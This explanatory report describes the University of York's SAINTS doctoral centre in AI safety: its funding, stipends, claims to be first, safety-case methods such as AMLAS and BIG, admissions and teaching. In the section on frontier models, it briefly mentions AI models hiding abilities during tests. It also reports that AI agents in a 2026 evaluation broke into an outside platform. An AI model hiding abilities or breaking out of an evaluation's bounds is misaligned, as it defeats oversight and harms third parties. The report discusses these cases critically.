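# The SAINTS doctoral centre at York: training PhD researchers from several disciplines in AI safety

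## What the SAINTS centre is and how it came about

SAINTS is a centre at the University of York, in the north of England, that trains PhD researchers in the safety of artificial intelligence. It takes people from law, philosophy, sociology, economics and the health sciences as well as computer science and engineering, and teaches them together. The first group started in September 2024, and the university plans to admit 60 people over five years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national body that brings together the public research councils, funds the centre.

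### The training model and the terms

In an ordinary UK PhD, a student finds a supervisor, often proposes the topic, and works on it largely alone for three or four years inside one department, with little compulsory teaching. Students in a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) still write a thesis (80,000 words at York), but the centre recruits them in yearly groups, called cohorts, which take shared training alongside their own research. In its answers to applicants for the 2023 round of AI centres, UKRI (2023) set a minimum of ten students a year, asked for a pool of at least 20 to 40 supervisors, and required every student to take a formal, assessed programme of taught courses. UKRI's guidance for full proposals (2023) fixed the length of funding at four years and allowed part-time study only at half of a full-time load or more.

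According to the University of Bristol's *Doctoral training models explained*, a CDT also concentrates on one subject area, which the funder has often chosen for strategic reasons. A Doctoral Training Partnership, another common way of funding PhDs in groups, covers a broad range of subjects that the university picks. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, Ana MacIntosh, the director of operations at SAINTS, calls running a CDT "a complex organisational challenge".

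The call for proposals had asked for graduates able to "develop and apply AI technology", and an applicant asked UKRI whether this meant everyone had to be able to code AI systems, or whether a centre could also train experts in ethics, law or policy. UKRI replied that the technical depth would depend on the discipline and the student's background. This mattered a good deal for a centre like York's, because it meant a centre could admit a lawyer who would write a law thesis, provided the lawyer came to understand the technology well enough to improve how people use it.

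York chose the "lifelong safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems" as its subject. An AI-enabled autonomous system (AI-AS), such as a self-driving car or a tool that recommends treatment for a patient, uses AI to act or decide with limited human direction. A system is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people or cause other serious harm. York's applicants gave the example of an AI-enabled cancer screening service in the bid summary that UKRI published. The software doesn't hurt anyone directly, but patients can die if it misses tumours, and its errors can affect a whole population.

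Safety assurance uses evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Testing is only part of it. Suppose a car's software recognises pedestrians in 99.9% of test images. Someone still has to argue that the images resemble the roads where the car will drive, that the remaining errors are tolerable, and that the rest of the car can cope with them. "Lifelong" means that this work continues after the system enters use.

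### From a research programme to a doctoral centre

York had been working on this problem for five years before it won a doctoral centre. In 2018 the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on engineering safety, set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme to study how to assure robots and autonomous systems. The £12 million programme ran until 2023. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world, trained more than 1,000 people and published 169 peer-reviewed papers. Its staff also wrote practical guidance, including AMLAS, a method for assuring the machine-learning parts of an autonomous system.

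The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* traces SAINTS to the programme team's conclusion that the field needed a steady supply of PhD graduates who could use its methods and work with industry, regulators and policy-makers. Short courses for a thousand people would not produce such graduates.

York entered UKRI's 2023 competition for AI centres. After panel meetings on 25 and 26 April, UKRI invited 32 outline proposals, including York's, to the full stage. On 31 October, the day before the government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, UKRI announced that it would fund 12 centres at 16 universities with £117 million in total. Partners added another £110 million in cash or in kind.

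York's share of the £117 million is harder to establish, because UKRI's announcement gives only the total, and York's own news item, *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023), repeats it. An equal split would give each of the 12 centres £9.75 million. UKRI later expected the centres to train about 900 students, and a split by student numbers would give SAINTS, with its 60, about £7.8 million. For comparison, Northumbria University's *Record funding boost enhances Northumbria's global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023) put that university's award at up to £9 million. A reasonable guess is that York received between £8 million and £10 million.

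York opened applications on 13 December 2023 and closed them five weeks later, on 17 January 2024. Eleven doctoral researchers started that September.

In 2024 the foundation and the university launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy as the successor to the older programme. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes it as a £10 million partnership. It does research and writes guidance, while SAINTS trains doctoral researchers. The two centres share senior people. MacIntosh is also director of strategic programmes at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and that centre's director, John McDermid, was on the team of eleven that bid for SAINTS. Ibrahim Habli, the director of SAINTS, was research director of the older Assuring Autonomy programme.

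This history helps explain the centre's outlook. Habli is a computer scientist who works on the design and assurance of safety-critical systems. On the day of the award, he told the University of York that methods for dealing with safety already exist, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". Many people who work on AI safety would dispute that, at least for the most capable systems, but it is a natural starting point for a group whose field developed around hazardous machines long before any of them used neural networks.

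### Size, home and name

The centre plans to admit about twelve people each September for five years. They study for four years full-time or eight years part-time, without the separate master's degree that some CDTs include. These figures come from *SAINTS CDT*, the University of York's question-and-answer page for applicants. If there is no gap between intakes, the last cohort will start in 2028 and its full-time members will finish in 2032. Part-time researchers may well still be studying when the grant ends. UKRI allows an extension in that case, but it stops paying to run the centre and covers only the student's own costs.

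It is unclear whether York is on course for 60. The first cohort had 11 people, so the other four would have to average slightly more than 12. York's programme pages and adverts give the target for later years but not the number of people who started in 2025 or 2026.

The researchers work mainly at the Institute for Safe Autonomy on the university's Campus East, and can also use their home department's facilities. York calls the institute the first of its kind in the world. UKRI's overview mistakenly lists Simon Parsons of the University of Lincoln as the head of SAINTS. Parsons led the bid for a different centre, on AI in farming and food.

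The name SAINTS has two expansions, which can make one centre look like two. UKRI awarded the grant for a "Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems (SAINTS)", and official lists still use that title. York now spells out the acronym as "Safe Artificial INTelligence Systems", which fits the letters. The newer version sounds broader because it drops "lifelong" and "autonomous", but the research does not seem to have broadened. The University of York's November 2025 advert, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, uses the new name and describes research on the lifelong safety assurance of increasingly autonomous systems.

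### Stipends

SAINTS pays tuition fees, a tax-free stipend and extra money for conferences. The stipend has risen with the national rate. York's Q&A page for 2025 applicants quoted a minimum of £19,237 a year, and the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a May advert for a PhD place in law, offered £20,780.

The stipend changed sharply for students starting in 2026. For 2026-27, the University of York advertised £31,000 for those with home fee status and £21,000 for everyone else. The difference comes from TechExpert, a government pilot that tops up the stipends of 500 domestic doctoral students by up to £10,000 a year. According to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025), the pilot is meant to test whether better pay makes a PhD a realistic alternative to an entry-level job in industry.

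Home fee status covers UK nationals and people with pre-settled status, if they meet residency requirements, and people with settled status or indefinite leave to remain. Although TechExpert is a technology scheme, its top-up very probably covers students in every SAINTS discipline. The UK government's *TechExpert* page lists SAINTS as a whole centre, and York's advert includes law, philosophy and sociology among the disciplines while basing the higher rate on fee status alone. Neither York nor the government confirms this explicitly.

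It is also unclear from York's advert how long the higher rate lasts. The University of Edinburgh promises it for all four years at its own centre for defence and security, in return for up to ten days a year of extra activities such as promoting technology careers. Edinburgh restricts it to students who start in 2026 and doesn't guarantee it for later cohorts. If the same terms apply at York, the researchers who started in 2024 and 2025 won't receive it. One sign that the scheme will continue in some form is that the University of Bristol is offering a stipend of £30,000 to home students who start in September 2027. York planned to open its competition for 2027 places in November or December 2026.

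The pilot fits poorly with the idea of a cohort. York usually turns away self-funded applicants, and one reason it gives is that full funding for all 60 places ensures "the same experience" for everyone. Two people who start together in 2026 and take the same courses may now live on incomes £10,000 apart. At most three people in a cohort of twelve will be on the lower rate, because UKRI lets a centre open no more than 30% of each year's new places to international applicants. Edinburgh faces the same problem and has acknowledged that international students already have higher costs and that it has no money to make up the difference.

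### Is it the UK's first?

York has described SAINTS as a national first from the beginning, but its wording has varied, and whether the claim is true depends on the wording. When applications opened, the University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called it the UK's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme" with a sole focus on AI safety. The adverts and applicant pages of 2025 drop "only" and call it the "first multidisciplinary" programme. The University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* also omits "multidisciplinary", calling it the "first PhD programme wholly dedicated to the safety of AI".

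The obvious rival is the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. UKRI funded it in its 2018 round for five yearly cohorts from 2019, and the second cohort, of 11 students, arrived in October 2020 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020), four years before the first SAINTS students started at York. Its flyer, King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, offered a four-year PhD on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and defined a safe system as one for which "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". York's researchers would want to add a good deal to that definition, but it is clearly about safety.

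This makes the third version false, unless "wholly dedicated" excludes King's and Imperial's London centre because it also studies trust. But that reading would exclude SAINTS too, since York's stated vision for it is to train people who will ensure "responsible and trustworthy AI".

"First multidisciplinary" is easier to defend. The London centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules in an explicit language that people can read and computers can check, whereas neural networks learn patterns from data. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* includes training in philosophy, ethics and responsible research, and according to the flyer, students will gain a deep understanding of the legal and social implications of AI. The centre can also call on academics in law, the social sciences and medicine. But its students all do their research on AI techniques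 and write theses about symbolic AI, whereas a doctoral researcher at York can write a thesis in law or philosophy. York therefore has a fair claim to be first, ahead of London, if "multidisciplinary" refers to the research. If it means that students learn from several disciplines, London has the better claim.

The word "only" in the 2023 version depends on the same reading. The London centre was still training students when York made the claim, and those who joined its fifth cohort in 2023 would not normally finish until 2027. King's had also proposed a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI in the 2023 competition. The proposal reached the last 32, as York's did, but UKRI did not select it as one of the 12 winners.

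## What the programme means by safety, and why it needs several disciplines

York's team proposed to train researchers who could design AI systems safely and check that the systems stay safe once people depend on them. The bid summary that UKRI published also includes the more political aim of helping to hold to account those who "hide behind apparent system complexity". It treats safety as necessary but not sufficient for trust, so even a safe system must be open to scrutiny.

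The programme is interested in what happens after launch because both the software and its surroundings change. Developers retrain a model from time to time or let it keep learning while in use. Staff also get used to it. A nurse who has seen a system get a thousand cases right will probably check the next one less carefully, and managers may start to give it decisions that people used to make. So the evidence that justified the launch can go out of date even if nobody changes the code.

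The cancer-screening service in the proposal shows why this is hard. The applicants wanted it to adapt to regional differences in clinical pathways (the steps that take a patient from referral to treatment) without harming patients or widening racial and socio-economic inequalities in health. Those aims can conflict. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cancers occur in an ethnic minority, and that the service finds 90% of cancers in every group. After developers retrain it for a new region, it finds 94% of cancers in the majority but only 80% in the minority. A hospital that looked only at the total would call the update a success, because the service now finds 926 cancers instead of 900, even though it misses 20 cancers in the minority instead of 10.

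Lifelong safety assurance has to catch changes like this one. The University of York divides its research on the subject into two themes. "Life-long safety" covers five problems:

- design and training for changing contexts
- testing for open and uncertain environments
- safe retraining and continual learning
- monitoring, with safety cases that developers keep up to date
- continuing checks that society can accept the system on ethical grounds

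The other theme, the safety of "increasingly autonomous" systems, concerns how people and machines divide work. Researchers study how to design systems in which a person and an AI work as a unit, how to pass control between them safely, how to make human oversight and the AI's explanations effective, and how to preserve human autonomy and responsibility. These problems would become pressing if a hospital let the screening service clear patients without a radiologist looking at their scans.

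### The argument for training the disciplines together

The fullest case for mixing disciplines comes from Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*. Four of its six authors were later on the team that bid for SAINTS. Applied to a doctoral centre, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers can't write down in advance everything that an autonomous system should do.
2. When such a system causes harm that nobody specified, foresaw or controlled, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.
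3. The injured person may also have nobody to claim compensation from.
4. These problems have the same causes, so engineers, philosophers and lawyers need each other's answers to judge whether a system is acceptably safe.
5. Researchers who will have to work in this way should train together.

Burton and colleagues defend the first four claims. The fifth is an extra step that a centre like SAINTS has to take for itself.

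They call the problem in the first claim the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. This is mainly a matter for engineers. A screening service should find the cancers that matter without alarming healthy people, but a specification has to turn that into something like a detection rate on a set of images. Machine learning software learns from examples instead of written rules, but someone still has to show that it learned the right thing. Burton and colleagues describe a driving system that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could hardly tell the frames apart.

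Engineers have always struggled to match specifications to intentions, as the authors admit, and a familiar solution is to narrow the job until they understand it, for example by keeping a driverless car to a few well-mapped streets. The authors argue that every such restriction gives up some of the benefit. A screening service that works with one type of scanner in one region may be safe, but it would be no use to the patients elsewhere for whom the applicants wanted it to adapt. This seems right, at least for systems that must work in many places.

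The second claim concerns the responsibility gap, and assessing it requires moral philosophy. To deserve blame, a person must have had relevant control over what happened and must have understood the action and its likely consequences. The designer of a system that learned its own behaviour may meet neither condition. But somebody chose to use the system, and a hospital that installs a service whose behaviour it can't predict and then doesn't monitor it surely deserves blame for doing so. Burton and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they say negligent ignorance is no excuse.

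In the remaining case, everyone took care and patients still went undiagnosed. But careful radiologists also miss tumours, and few people would call that a gap in morality. The gap is therefore narrower than its name suggests, and York's researchers have since become more cautious about it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, write that responsibility and liability gaps "arguably arise".

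To narrow the gap, Burton and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. A mixed design team would judge particular cases, compare its judgements with general principles, and revise both until they agree. The screening team could decide before release whether it would ever accept more missed cancers in one group to get a better overall result. That would give its members more control over the outcome, and so more responsibility for it. Burton and colleagues point out that the method doesn't cover what people do to the system after the design phase. It also doesn't guarantee that the judgements a team agrees on are right.

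The liability gap is a question for lawyers. If a radiologist negligently misses a tumour, the patient can claim against the hospital that employs the radiologist without proving that the hospital itself did anything wrong. This is vicarious liability, and it requires the employee to have committed a tort, a civil wrong. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a tort. The patient could try to show that the hospital was careless, but a hospital that followed the manufacturer's guidance probably wasn't.

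Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. Under English law in 2019, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 let victims claim without proving fault, but it probably didn't cover software supplied without a physical medium. Manufacturers also had a defence if the defect arose after they supplied the product, which could easily happen with a service that keeps learning. The gap is smaller if a doctor makes the final decision, but it remains because the doctor may have reasonably relied on the software.

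Parliament could close this gap without help from engineers, and for automated vehicles it partly did so in 2018 by making insurers liable. Burton and colleagues call that solution ad hoc and propose a general statute that would treat the system as a person solely to make its user liable. A court would need engineers' help to apply that statute, because it would have to decide whether the software's mistake would have been negligent in a person, and it would need to know what competent software can do.

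The fourth claim rests on three shared causes: unpredictable surroundings, unpredictable systems, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. These don't by themselves show why a hospital couldn't just hire a lawyer. The paper also argues that the disciplines must interact continually, because an ethical or legal problem may require a different design. This is a good argument for collaboration but a weaker one for joint doctoral training, because people from different professions often work together without having trained together. The paper doesn't discuss joint training.

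None of the six authors is a sociologist or economist either, so the three gaps don't explain why SAINTS wants sociologists and economists. The screening update explains this better.

### What each discipline would ask about the update

An engineer would first ask whether the fall from 90% to 80% is real, since with only 100 cancers in the group, chance could explain some of it. If so, the engineer would look for the cause and for a way to catch similar falls before release. A lawyer would ask who retrained the model, who approved it, and whether the hospital had a duty to check the results for each group. A philosopher would ask whether finding 36 more cancers in one group can justify missing ten more in another, and whether the answer changes if the second group already had worse health.

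A sociologist might ask why the training data contained so few useful scans from the minority, and what staff do in practice when the software raises an alert. Official procedures are a poor guide to this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care, where nurses should have a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, a doctor sometimes tells the nurse to start and writes the prescription later. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment.

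A health economist would count the false alarms and unnecessary biopsies as well as the cancers, and compare the update with other ways of spending the money, such as a second human reading, which might find the ten missed cancers at a tolerable cost. None of these people can do this work alone. For instance, the economist needs the engineer's error rates, and the lawyer needs to know whether staff could realistically have noticed the problem.

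### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

York brings such answers together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and railway industries followed after their own disasters. The operator has to argue that it has met a goal set by the regulator. This approach suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can.

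Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed. Critics also point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Although the York group has built much of its work on safety cases, it concedes that industries adopt them because they look sensible.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide template arguments for the machine-learning part of a system and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages, which for the screening service would look something like this:

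1. **Scoping:** the team states what the model does within the service and how its errors could harm patients.
2. **Safety requirements:** it turns those hazards into measurable targets, such as a minimum detection rate for each group of patients.
3. **Data management:** it justifies the training and test data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Model learning:** it trains the model with the safety requirements in mind and explains its design choices.
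5. **Verification:** it checks whether the model meets the requirements, including on poor or unusual scans.
6. **Deployment:** it checks that the model still meets them inside the working service, and monitors it there.

Applying AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence.

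An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what the model-learning stage can achieve. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes of dose are dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers retrained the model with information about the relative change in dose and a penalty for large changes. The rate fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The comparison used past records, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

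*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before they release it. This is an important limitation for lifelong safety. A hospital could repeat the six stages each time it retrained the screening model, but it couldn't do so if the model changed with every patient. This is one reason safe continual learning is on York's list of research problems.

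### What the BIG argument adds

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that someone else has set. If the hospital required only an overall detection rate of 92%, the retrained screening model would pass. Habli and colleagues use BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") to place the argument about the model inside two larger arguments.

The argument directly above the model covers the whole system, including the people who use it, the conditions it will operate in and the safeguards around it. The top argument is ethical and uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy and be just. Its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". The team must also show that no group bears only the risks and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The screening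 update would very likely fail here, and the team would have to go back and set a requirement for each group.

BIG does not provide a way to settle the ethical questions it raises. Two honest teams could fill in the same template and disagree about whether the update was equitable. Habli and colleagues say that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they call for case studies on real AI systems.

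York's work also shows some tension over how broadly to define "safety". Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on moral, social and economic harms. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term has already widened to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. Yet Habli also directs SAINTS, whose research includes "societal and ethical acceptability". BIG suggests a way to reconcile the two positions, because it treats safety as one ethical principle among several. On this view, a missed tumour is a safety problem, and if tumours are missed more often in some groups of patients than in others, that is also a problem of justice.

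*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate. A narrow definition of AI safety would make it harder to explain why the York programme includes a sociologist.

### Does the approach suit frontier models?

All of this works best when a system has a stated use, as a car or a screening service does. But frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, may be used for tasks as different as writing software and giving medical advice. Many researchers worry less about their errors in a particular job than about dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

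The centre's staff differ on how seriously to take such worries. Jennifer Chubb, its lead for responsible AI, wanted people to ask of proposed new uses "if we need to use it at all" (University of York, *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb*, June 2024). Habli, in an interview from the same month, hoped that billionaires and politicians would "get bored of the existential risk narrative". MacIntosh said that AI systems are tools and that she wasn't worried about them running away by themselves (University of York interview, undated, probably after July 2024). By contrast, Richard Wilson, the centre's AI lead, predicted human-level performance in most technical and creative jobs in the near to medium future, and massive disruption to society (University of York, *Meet Professor Richard Wilson*, undated).

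The centre's public tone has changed since Habli's interview. By March 2025, Habli and colleagues called work on the large-scale risks of frontier models "significant and essential", but complained that it neglected more immediate harms. In 2026, SAINTS researchers advertised a panel at the York Festival of Ideas by saying that control of advanced AI had become "a serious policy discussion".

York's considered reply to the frontier objection is *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), in which McDermid and two colleagues look for ways to join two kinds of safety. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, and upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do wherever people use it. If a shipping company adapts a language model to plan voyages for autonomous vessels, for example, its engineers need to know the model's general weaknesses as well as the hazards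 of the route.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of York, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Once models have those abilities, developers must show that nobody will use them to cause unacceptable harm, which is much harder.

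York has less to offer on this point. Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any context. But their template for general-purpose models mostly redraws a structure other researchers proposed, and they say such work is at an early stage. They also argue, using the example of biological weapons, that a model can't cause the harm on its own, because the harm also requires a malicious person with the means to act on the model's answers.

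That is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but less so for one that acts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A safety case that began with the intended use of a finished product would have come too late. A York engineer could fairly answer that the test was a use whose hazards someone should have analysed, and that containment and monitoring are ordinary safety engineering. But the engineer would still need to know what the agents could do and were inclined to do, which AMLAS wasn't designed to find out.

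The charge is therefore stronger against York's methods than against the centre's aims. Human oversight and the safe transfer of control are research problems for coding agents as much as for cars. York's suggested reading for applicants also includes two papers from outside its own tradition, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

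## How students are chosen, mixed and taught

York calls SAINTS a multidisciplinary programme, but in the summary UKRI published, its team promised to train 60 "interdisciplinary researchers". Multidisciplinary work sets several disciplines side by side, while interdisciplinary work combines their methods on one question. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer both study the retrained cancer-screening service. Their work is multidisciplinary if the engineer measures the error rates, the lawyer reviews the case law and they put their separate reports in one document. It becomes interdisciplinary if the lawyer uses the error rates to argue about what a careful hospital would have noticed, and the engineer then redesigns the monitoring so that staff could notice it.

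A rough test of whether two people's work is interdisciplinary is whether they need each other to finish it. They don't if each writes half of a report and they staple the halves together. A centre can become multidisciplinary simply by admitting the right mix of people, but to train interdisciplinary researchers it also has to make them depend on each other's expertise.

### Getting in

To start in September 2025, a law graduate would normally need a first-class degree, or an upper second (the next class down) plus a master's. According to the University of York's *Frequently asked questions*, relevant work experience or equivalent qualifications can also count. York prefers applicants who have built AI systems but doesn't require this. People who already have a PhD can apply.

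York turns away anyone who wants to study part-time while keeping a full-time job. UKRI won't pay them a stipend, and York warns that clashes with work would make them miss training and workshops. This is reasonable for a programme built on cohorts, but practising solicitors and nurses, who know things about courts and wards that recent graduates don't, would have to give up their jobs or at least cut their hours to join.

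At the first stage, applicants tell York about their qualifications, current studies and expected grades. They don't need a supervisor or a research proposal. York tells them not to contact the co-investigators, the academics who won the grant together, because these academics help choose the students. Applicants with questions can attend a webinar, and SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)* advertised two for the 2026 intake.

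York avoids tying a project to one discipline before anyone from another has seen it. That would happen in an ordinary PhD application, where a law graduate would first have to interest a law professor in a law topic.

Successful applicants then spend a day at the Institute for Safe Autonomy, where they have an interview and take part in team activities with other candidates. York wants its application process to assess collaborative as well as academic ability. The team activities are the first step that could reveal interdisciplinary ability, because they can show whether candidates can explain their subject to an outsider and change their minds when the outsider knows better. But the evidence is weak, because people behave well for a day when a funded place depends on it, and group exercises tend to favour confident talkers. York's applicant pages don't explain how the assessors allow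 for this.

York asks for references and proof of qualifications only after making an offer. The process can be quick. York advertised for law graduates on 2 May 2025, closed applications on 19 May, held the selection day on 10 June and planned to send offers in the week of 16 June.

Prenika Anand, who joined the first cohort in 2024, describes a slightly different order in the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024): an initial screening, then an expression of interest and research proposal, and finally an interview and group assessment. York may have dropped the proposal after the first year, or Anand may have been referring to a short statement of research interests. Anand liked being able to concentrate on research questions first and leave the references and academic records for later.

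### Choosing a project after the offer

Students work out their projects with supervisors after York has made them an offer. Each project has to fit the student's skills, the team's approach to its research theme, and the data and case studies available. This timing probably helps interdisciplinary work more than anything else in the admissions process. A law graduate who writes a proposal alone will almost certainly write a law proposal. If the graduate waits until after the offer, an engineer can point out that the interesting legal question depends on a technical fact, or that the planned question rests on a mistake about how the software works.

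The disadvantage is that students have less control over their topics. Someone with a firm idea may find that York has no data for it, or that the team would rather work on something else. Anand's experience is reassuring, although it is only one case. Anand had written a master's dissertation at Oxford on whether digital health technology prevents social isolation in older people, and came to York wanting to study AI and ageism. By October 2025, according to Audible's podcast *The Silver lAIning Series* (2025), Anand was researching the psychological safety of AI for older adults, a more specific topic within the same area of interest.

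Anand also advises applicants to think about which aspect of AI safety or risk concerns them most, and credits practical work experience with shaping an initial research question. So applicants don't need a proposal, but having a research question very likely helps.

### Keeping the disciplines in balance

York sets no quotas by discipline. It says the number of people it takes from each depends on the quality of the candidates. But a cohort has only about twelve places and York names eight disciplines, which is an average of about one and a half places each.

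Cohorts this small can lack a discipline by chance. Suppose that lawyers win one place in twelve on average, and that York fills each place independently. The probability that a cohort of twelve has no lawyer is then (11/12)¹², or about 35%. Over five cohorts, there is an 89% chance that at least one has none. The engineers in that cohort could still talk to a lawyer in the year above, but they wouldn't have one in their group work.

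On 1 May 2025, SAINTS CDT (2025) announced an extra recruitment round for that September, "prompted by further partner support", and welcomed applicants with backgrounds in computer science or sociology. The next day, the University of York advertised for law graduates, but only those with home fee status, because of funding restrictions.

Neither announcement explains why York picked those three subjects. The simplest explanation is that the main round had left the cohort short of them, but the new partners may have asked for them, or those departments may have had supervisors to spare. The inclusion of computer science suggests that a centre for AI safety can run short of computer scientists, even though one might expect them to be the easiest students to find.

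The advert for 2026 entry was again open to every discipline, so the extra round looks like a one-off correction. The round was a sensible compromise because it let York target particular subjects without promising places to any of them. But it depended on extra support that arrived after the main round, and York can't count on that every year.

### Programming for everyone

All SAINTS researchers need basic programming skills. Those who don't have them must attend a "boot camp" just before the programme starts in September. York doesn't say how long the boot camp lasts or which programming language it teaches.

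With basic programming skills, the law graduate could, for instance, split the screening service's results by ethnic group without help and see that the detection rate had fallen in one of them. They would still need an engineer to find out why, but they could ask the engineer a precise question and understand the answer, which is roughly what interdisciplinary work requires.

York has no matching requirement for computer scientists, who don't need to know any law or philosophy before they arrive, and there is no philosophy boot camp. Their suggested reading list includes a call for a sociology of AI and an article by Simon Chesterman on AI and legal personality, but York says reading any of it is "by no means essential".

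This is defensible, because programming takes practice and the later AI courses may well assume some of it, whereas a good teacher can explain negligence to engineers who have never heard of it. York also seems to treat the disciplines more equally once term begins. Its taught courses cover the legal, ethical and societal sides of the research as well as the technical side. Anand describes the first month as interdisciplinary training "tailored for absolute beginners in those particular disciplines", which would mean that engineers and lawyers each start the other's subject from the beginning.

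Still, the entry rule gives computing a special status. All students have to learn some of its methods in advance, but they don't have to study the other disciplines until October. The University of Bath treats disciplines more evenly. ART-AI, its doctoral centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI, divides its field into three areas: computer science, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Students take specialist courses in their home discipline and introductory courses in the other two. They also take four compulsory units, two of which prepare them for interdisciplinary research and for planning an interdisciplinary thesis, and they need 60% overall to go on to the research phase. York may well also ensure that its computer scientists study the humanities and social sciences, but it hasn't set out its rules as plainly.

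### The taught courses

Students spend a "significant amount" of their first six months on taught courses and teamwork, with both group and individual assessments. Six months is an eighth of a full-time student's PhD. Some skills teaching continues afterwards, but students then focus mainly on team research and their own topics. The teams work on "grand challenges" within one of the centre's two research themes, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*.

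Colin Paterson, who designs the programme of study, told the University of York that the modules should allow the cohort to "speak the same language". This is difficult because the disciplines often use the same word for different things. A statistician uses "bias" to mean a systematic error in an estimate, while a sociologist is more likely to mean unfair treatment. The screening service could have either problem without the other, so a mixed team that hadn't noticed the difference could think it agreed while its members were discussing different problems.

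A common vocabulary doesn't by itself make anyone's work interdisciplinary. The group assessments could do more if each part of the task depends on the rest, so that students have to cooperate. If they can hand in separate technical, legal and ethical parts, they will probably divide the work along those lines and learn little from each other.

The University of York's undergraduate module *Legal Practice, AI & Computer Science* shows how students from different disciplines can work together. Mixed teams of law and computer science students build an AI solution to a real problem that raises legal and ethical issues. They have to consider the law as well as the product's design, costs and risks, so a legal objection can force a change to the software. The module isn't part of SAINTS, and York hasn't described the SAINTS group tasks in similar detail.

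York's web pages for SAINTS don't list the titles, contents or credits of its courses. The copy of the university's general module catalogue in UniversityDB's *Modules at University of York* includes an introductory course labelled for York's doctoral centre in fusion power, but none of the 90 or so computer science modules listed around it has a SAINTS label. The centre may run its teaching outside the catalogue, since the PhD doesn't include a master's degree.

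University of York modules on related subjects are not necessarily part of SAINTS training. For example, *Robotics and Autonomous System Safety* is a 10-credit module on how assurance must change to deal with AI, but its description does not connect it with SAINTS. The module also assumes that students already understand safety-critical engineering, so it would be a strange choice for beginners.

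### Who teaches what

The division of responsibilities is better documented. Most of the roles below come from University of York staff profiles, and Stoneham's comes from a SAINTS CDT post.

| Person | Field | Part in the training |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Paterson | Computer science | Co-leads training; leads on professional and academic skills |
| Richard Wilson | Machine learning | Oversees the two AI courses |
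| Phillip Morgan | Private law | Leads the legal training; coordinates law supervisors |
| Tom Stoneham | Philosophy | Leads on ethics |
| Jennifer Chubb | Philosophy and social science | Coordinates training in responsible AI |
| Cynthia Iglesias | Health economics | Leads on health economics and health sciences; runs the equality, diversity and inclusion strategy |

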